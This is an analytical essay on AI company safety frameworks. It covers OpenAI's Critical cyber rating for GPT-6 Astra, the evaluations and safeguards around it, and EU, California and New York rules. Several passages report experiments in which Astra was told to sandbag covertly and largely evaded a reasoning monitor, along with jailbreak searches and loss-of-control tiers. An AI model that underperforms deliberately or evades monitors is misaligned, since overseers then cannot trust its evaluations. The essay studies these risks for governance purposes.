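Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

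The threshold accounts for only part of this response. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Days before the announcement about Astra, staff had also told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research" to improve security. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to pause work that lacked the new controls and to monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also encrypted copies of the model and introduced alignment tests that each version had to pass before staff could use it.

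Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the halt clause in its Preparedness Framework is read. The framework commits the company to halt further development at Critical "until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" that are good enough. On the loosest reading, OpenAI can end the halt just by writing the standards down. It listed its new controls in the same post that announced the possible crossing, so on that reading it could already have met the condition for resuming development. Fortune understood the clause as a commitment to pause development of the model while the company worked out further protections.

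OpenAI's response fell between the two readings. It stopped the work that lacked the new controls, let compliant work go on, and continued with smaller training runs. Another passage in the framework supports this approach by requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which implies that development can continue. But in practice, "halt" did not mean a period with no training of the model.

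### How strong was the evidence?

A model reaches Critical for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but probably did so partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different flaw, from 2024, that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had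 reported.

In the most convincing tests, which had no known answer, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and to take over an operating system. They were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra, which could direct up to 64 subagents, broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

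Irregular, an outside security company, gave a more mixed account. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. One flaw Astra found let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

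The definition requires "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has published detailed accounts of only two, and its outside tester, Irregular, found none. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result, called the other findings promising but incomplete, and kept its model at High. Its decision not to do so is some of the best evidence against the charge that companies interpret their thresholds to suit themselves.

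### What customers received

The Critical rating describes what Astra can do without its usual protections. Ordinary customers could use far less of its hacking ability, while vetted defenders could use most of it through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

| Type of request | Completed by standard Astra | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write an attack that proves a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
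| Simulate an attacker in authorised testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

On a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the purpose of the programme, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI protects the standard version with several layers of safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of deceptive ones, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate systems scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and accounts that look risky get a stricter version of the model. OpenAI used at least 200,000 GPU-hours to search for ways around these safeguards. It found some new ones that got the model to help with attacks, and says it has dealt with them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's standard for a serious failure.

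The protection against Astra's own misconduct has a more obvious weakness. It relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works for customers and can stop it, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, researchers told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

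This matters more for the ratings than for break-ins, because the ratings depend on the assumption that a model performs as well as it can when tested. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperforms unless told to. Break-ins leave more evidence than a wrong answer does. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could see its actions and reasoning caught every successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it does so in realistic tasks.

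OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on all these safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders tested parts of the system, but the release did not require their approval.

### Restraint or a condition of release?

The threshold mostly set conditions for release. OpenAI had promised only to make a Critical model safe enough before releasing it, and by its own judgement it did so within four weeks. The restrictions on ordinary customers are the more lasting effect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepts that they also stop some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

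Without the threshold, Astra would presumably have come out somewhat earlier and with weaker protections. It is hard to say how much earlier, because the breach at Hugging Face would have slowed OpenAI down anyway.

Release would have been harder under the 2023 version of the framework, which required safeguards to bring a model's rating down to Medium first. The 2.4% figure in the table would have supported a Medium rating for the standard version of the model, but it is difficult to see how a model that writes working attacks for 92% of its vetted users' requests could qualify. The 2025 version of the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized this at the time because the sections on safeguards did not state how sure the company had to be that they worked.

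OpenAI's candour about Astra is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if admitting a crossing meant shelving a finished model for a year. Holden Karnofsky has argued that staff at Anthropic feel pressure to deny a crossing when the consequence is severe. OpenAI faced a delay of only a few weeks. It also launched a product with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and may not mind having the first model powerful enough for its top rating.

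Soon afterwards, at the end of September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical for cyberattack.

### The rewrite of the framework

By November OpenAI had therefore released three models rated Critical, the highest level on its cyber scale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's own findings about the newer two. They are its most capable released models for cybersecurity, their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped until OpenAI adjusted them, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks are "not nothing" but doubts that they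 would be enough if it mattered most. None of these changes could affect the cyber rating, because even a model much better at hacking would still be rated Critical.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a High model needs but leaves the standard for Critical to be specified later. This is the main problem that OpenAI's rewrite of the framework needs to solve. Axios noted that most of the existing document dates from 2023, when Critical was a distant prospect, which helps to explain the omission. In August, OpenAI said that the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

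OpenAI now has plenty of material for that standard. Under one especially promising new rule, if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The rule is also triggered by a model's behavior, so it would apply to a misbehaving model whatever its rating. However, the rule is an internal practice, so OpenAI can drop it without telling anyone. Putting it in the framework would at least make its removal visible.

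It would also be useful to add a level above the present Critical, or to require a new decision, based on new evidence, for each further jump in hacking ability. Otherwise the framework will provide the least guidance on the most dangerous models.

### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic reached a similar point four months before OpenAI, but its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

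Anthropic kept its model from the general public for about two months, roughly twice as long as OpenAI took between first warning about Astra and releasing it. By this crude measure, Anthropic was the more cautious company even though it had no threshold, while one would have expected the reverse from their frameworks alone.

OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year earlier, so outsiders could compare the test results with it and argue, for example, that Irregular's findings fell short of it. They had no such standard for Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic had not said in advance how good at hacking a model must be before the company restricts access, or what safeguards would justify lifting the restriction.

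The lack of a threshold also distorts public comparisons. Axios described Astra's rating as "the first time any model has posed such a risk", but it was the first time any company had applied OpenAI's Critical label. Mythos Preview had already shown in April that it could find many serious flaws. Finding them meets only half of OpenAI's first condition, but the model would have been Critical then if it could also turn many of them into working attacks by itself.

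### What other companies' thresholds would say

The same exercise can be done in other domains. Every entry in the last column below is a judgement, because no company has published results from testing its models against a rival's thresholds.

| Domain | Model | Under its own company's framework | Under another company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | ChatGPT agent | High | Probably past Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which was similar |
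| Cyberattack | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Probably at Google's CCL, so Google would need a safety case; no threshold at Anthropic |
| Cyberattack | Claude Mythos Preview | No threshold | High at OpenAI, and possibly Critical |
| Automated research | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Unclear at Anthropic, which tests the speed of the whole company's progress |
| Persuasion | GPT-5.4 | No threshold | Unclear at Google, which keeps its alert level secret |
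| Evading oversight | GPT-6 Astra | No threshold | Plausibly at Google's Tracked Capability Level |

The companies' ratings are most consistent in biology, where they have worked longest and use similar definitions. For cyberattacks, the same model could trigger a halt at one company, require a safety case at another and trigger nothing at the third.

Most of the thresholds that companies have declared crossed are in misuse domains with fairly well-established tests. The exception is automated research, where the danger comes from the company's own use of its models and the measurements are contested. But this pattern is little evidence about the remaining domains, because nobody has set thresholds for them.

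The reasons for the missing thresholds differ by domain. For nuclear weapons, measurement is difficult, and no public evidence shows whether current models are dangerous. For persuasion, researchers can measure the ability well and have found it strong, but they have not shown how it would lead to severe harm. For evading oversight, OpenAI has both a measurement and a plausible route to harm, and the ability rose sharply between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's only remaining reason for not setting a threshold there is that the harm would be indirect.

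OpenAI accepts immature tests for biological weapons, so it could not fairly object that its tests for sandbagging are too immature. None of its four current tests for the Critical level in biology involves making a weapon. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect what the protein does, and in another, it predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Three of the four tests are new. OpenAI set provisional passing scores for them after consulting 14 outside experts, and says it expects to change those scores.

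| Test for Critical in biology | Astra's best score | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of modified viral shells | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four. It also scored well below the thresholds on two older tests that OpenAI had retired at the same time (0% against 30%, and 11% against 90%), so retiring them did not hide a bad result. Mowshowitz doubts that the later GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident of this.

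This is a reasonable way to watch for a danger that nobody can test directly, and it would be easy to apply to sandbagging. OpenAI could adopt a provisional rule that once its monitors catch fewer than half of the cases in which it tells a model to underperform covertly, it will stop relying on that model's low scores in any domain unless other evidence supports them. On the test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught far fewer than half, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost nothing from either Astra or Sol. The rule would therefore have applied to Astra's release, including to the judgement that it was not Critical in biology.

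## Do laws cover the dangers that company frameworks leave out?

Each company still chooses its own thresholds, and many critics want governments to set them instead. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the US Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust.

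The European Union, California and New York already have rules for frontier models. A law that names a danger can require a company to assess it, to set a threshold for it, or to stop when a model reaches the threshold. For persuasion, a duty to assess would make OpenAI test how well its models change people's minds. A duty to set a threshold would make it decide in advance what level of persuasiveness is unacceptable. Only a duty to stop would require it to keep a model that reaches that level off the market.

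### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

The part of the code about severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four that every signatory must assess:

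- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This covers most of what the voluntary frameworks leave out. The chapter treats misalignment, deception, self-replication and AI that improves AI as possible causes of losing control, so companies have to consider them but need not set a threshold for each. Companies must also look for risks beyond the four, such as threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. That partly answers Mowshowitz's objection that companies prepare only for the dangers they have listed.

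For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies may use other criteria only for risks outside the four, so the code does require thresholds, even for manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this because companies have to decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, rather than at their discretion around the time of release.

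The top cyberattack tier in OpenAI's legal document closely matches the Critical level that Astra met in September. Because the document must include a tier that has not yet been reached, OpenAI would apparently need to add a fourth tier to offer such a model in Europe. The version it published in May does not have one.

A company also has a duty not to develop, release or use a model unless it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate the model's ability. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks.

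But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. The largest effect Google has reported of a model on people's beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6. Google could set its manipulation tier at an odds ratio of 5 and a competitor could choose 10, and both would have measurable tiers that their models had not reached. Both would have to justify their choice to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the code, so the outcome depends on how firmly the office challenges them.

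The AI Office at least receives more information than the public does. Companies must give it their unredacted framework and a report on each model before release. They must also normally have outside evaluators test the model, and the chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 working days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

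### Who signed, and who can enforce it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

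From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The recall power matters most here because it lets a public authority stop a model that its developer considers safe. For signatories, the Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether they follow the code.

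The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff for this. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier. They had also written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would be trained with more than 10^25 computing operations within a few years. Above that level, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

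### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, uses a narrower list. In the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
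- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, people would be overseeing the model, so the attack would seem to fall outside the definition however much damage it did. Yet OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack mainly concerns this kind of misuse.

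Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company defines the thresholds it uses, but the company chooses them. The law requires the company to stop at a threshold only if its own framework does. The company can change the framework if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

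A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. One such fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The fine alone would not deter a company from releasing a valuable model, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

SB 53 adds some requirements on misalignment. Companies must manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four break-ins of 2026 probably did not qualify, since they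 involved data and accounts and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

| Danger | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Named | Absent, apart from fraud by an unsupervised model |
| Misalignment and deception | Covered as loss of control | Covered if the model evades control |
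| Autonomous replication | Listed as a cause of loss of control | Covered if the model evades control |
| Automated AI research | Listed as a cause of loss of control | Not named |

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers almost the same dangers as California's law and also leaves the thresholds to the companies. The main differences, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

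A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, for example on what companies must report or publish. Such rules could make the thresholds easier to compare. From 2028 the office will report on incidents to the governor and legislature, and can recommend changes to the law.

### What the companies' legal documents add

Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it plans to comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, neither of which has a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

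Anthropic partly explains the difference in a footnote to that policy, where it reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could therefore be catastrophic under California law but not under Anthropic's policy. This supports Williams and Freund's guess about why the company dropped cyberattack, although it would have been more helpful for Anthropic to say so directly.

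The laws seem to have affected what Anthropic covers. The company had added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework by July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. California's law doesn't cover manipulation, so the European code is the most likely reason.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets levels for loss of control, but it is unclear what happens when a model reaches one. The middle tier describes a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Such a monitor rarely caught Astra underperforming when researchers told it to, so Astra may be close to this tier. OpenAI lists no particular safeguards for the tier and promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

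The published document is a summary. The full version may describe the safeguards for each tier, as the European code requires it to, and may also include tiers for manipulation, which the public version lacks. But OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, while the code requires those estimates for all four. Unless the full version is different, OpenAI does not appear to be meeting the code on manipulation.

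The code also weakens OpenAI's argument that secrecy prevents it from testing its models for nuclear weapons risks. It suggests "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests on unclassified problems that require similar skills. But the code treats all four kinds of weapon as one risk, so OpenAI could argue that its biological and chemical tiers are enough.

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company names a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. If OpenAI broke the promise, the Attorney General probably could not penalise it for failing to comply with its SB 53 framework. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, so OpenAI could still be penalised for claiming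 to have halted when it had not.

### Proposals for government thresholds

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's SB 53 as a first step. Governments face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check and use to write better rules later.

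Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are sensible priorities, and the last would fill one of the clearest gaps in the state's law, SB 53. So far the law provides little verification, because it gives state officials summaries and incident reports but no power to test a model. One writer of their report has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though both finished work on the report first.

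Others think the evidence already justifies firmer rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls "mere transparency" insufficient, pointing out that companies had already reported higher biological risks and the use of their models in cyberattacks.

Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, companies would no longer choose their own thresholds. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. This approach is modeled on the US Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and would test them against real incidents. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

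This would prevent one model from getting three different ratings at three companies. It would still leave gaps, because the three hazards don't include persuasion or automated AI research. Anthropic's June proposal includes automated research but also leaves out persuasion. The European code is the only one of these rules and proposals that names persuasion.

The companies have asked for binding rules. OpenAI wants Congress to require models to pass evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The bill would create a legal duty to stop at a far lower level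 of harm than Anthropic uses in its own policy. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### Objections to thresholds fixed by law

A legal threshold can go out of date faster than a legislature can change it, as the EU's computing threshold already has. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice between February and July 2026. If Congress had written the February version into law, companies might have had to use it for years. The European safety chapter's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even that could be too slow, since OpenAI released all three of its Critical models within three months.

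This is a good reason to keep exact test scores out of statutes. It is a weaker objection to the November proposal, because agencies would set the levels and could presumably revise them without a new law.

Another objection, that companies have most of the relevant expertise, holds for automated research, where much of the evidence is inside the companies, but not for nuclear weapons, where the government has the classified knowledge that OpenAI says it lacks. Governments can also hire experts. The European drafters pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and hiring faster than usual.

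Laws must also be clear enough for companies to know whether they are complying. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same objection would apply to a law that banned models capable of "undermining human control" without defining a test. If lawmakers demand a measurable threshold before a good test exists, companies may choose one that is easy to measure but nearly useless, like xAI's limit on dishonesty.

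The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts to discuss standard risk tiers. It suggests estimating expected harm numerically where possible and using systematic qualitative analysis elsewhere. Anthropic prefers that outside bodies decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

Either approach would let a government require companies to address persuasion or misalignment without writing a number into law. Most of these objections are about who sets the level, and they give little reason to let companies keep choosing which dangers to cover. Europe has already separated the two decisions by naming the risks and letting companies propose the tiers. Whether that works will depend on what the Commission does when a company's tiers are weak or missing. The Commission could start by asking OpenAI for its tiers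 on manipulation.
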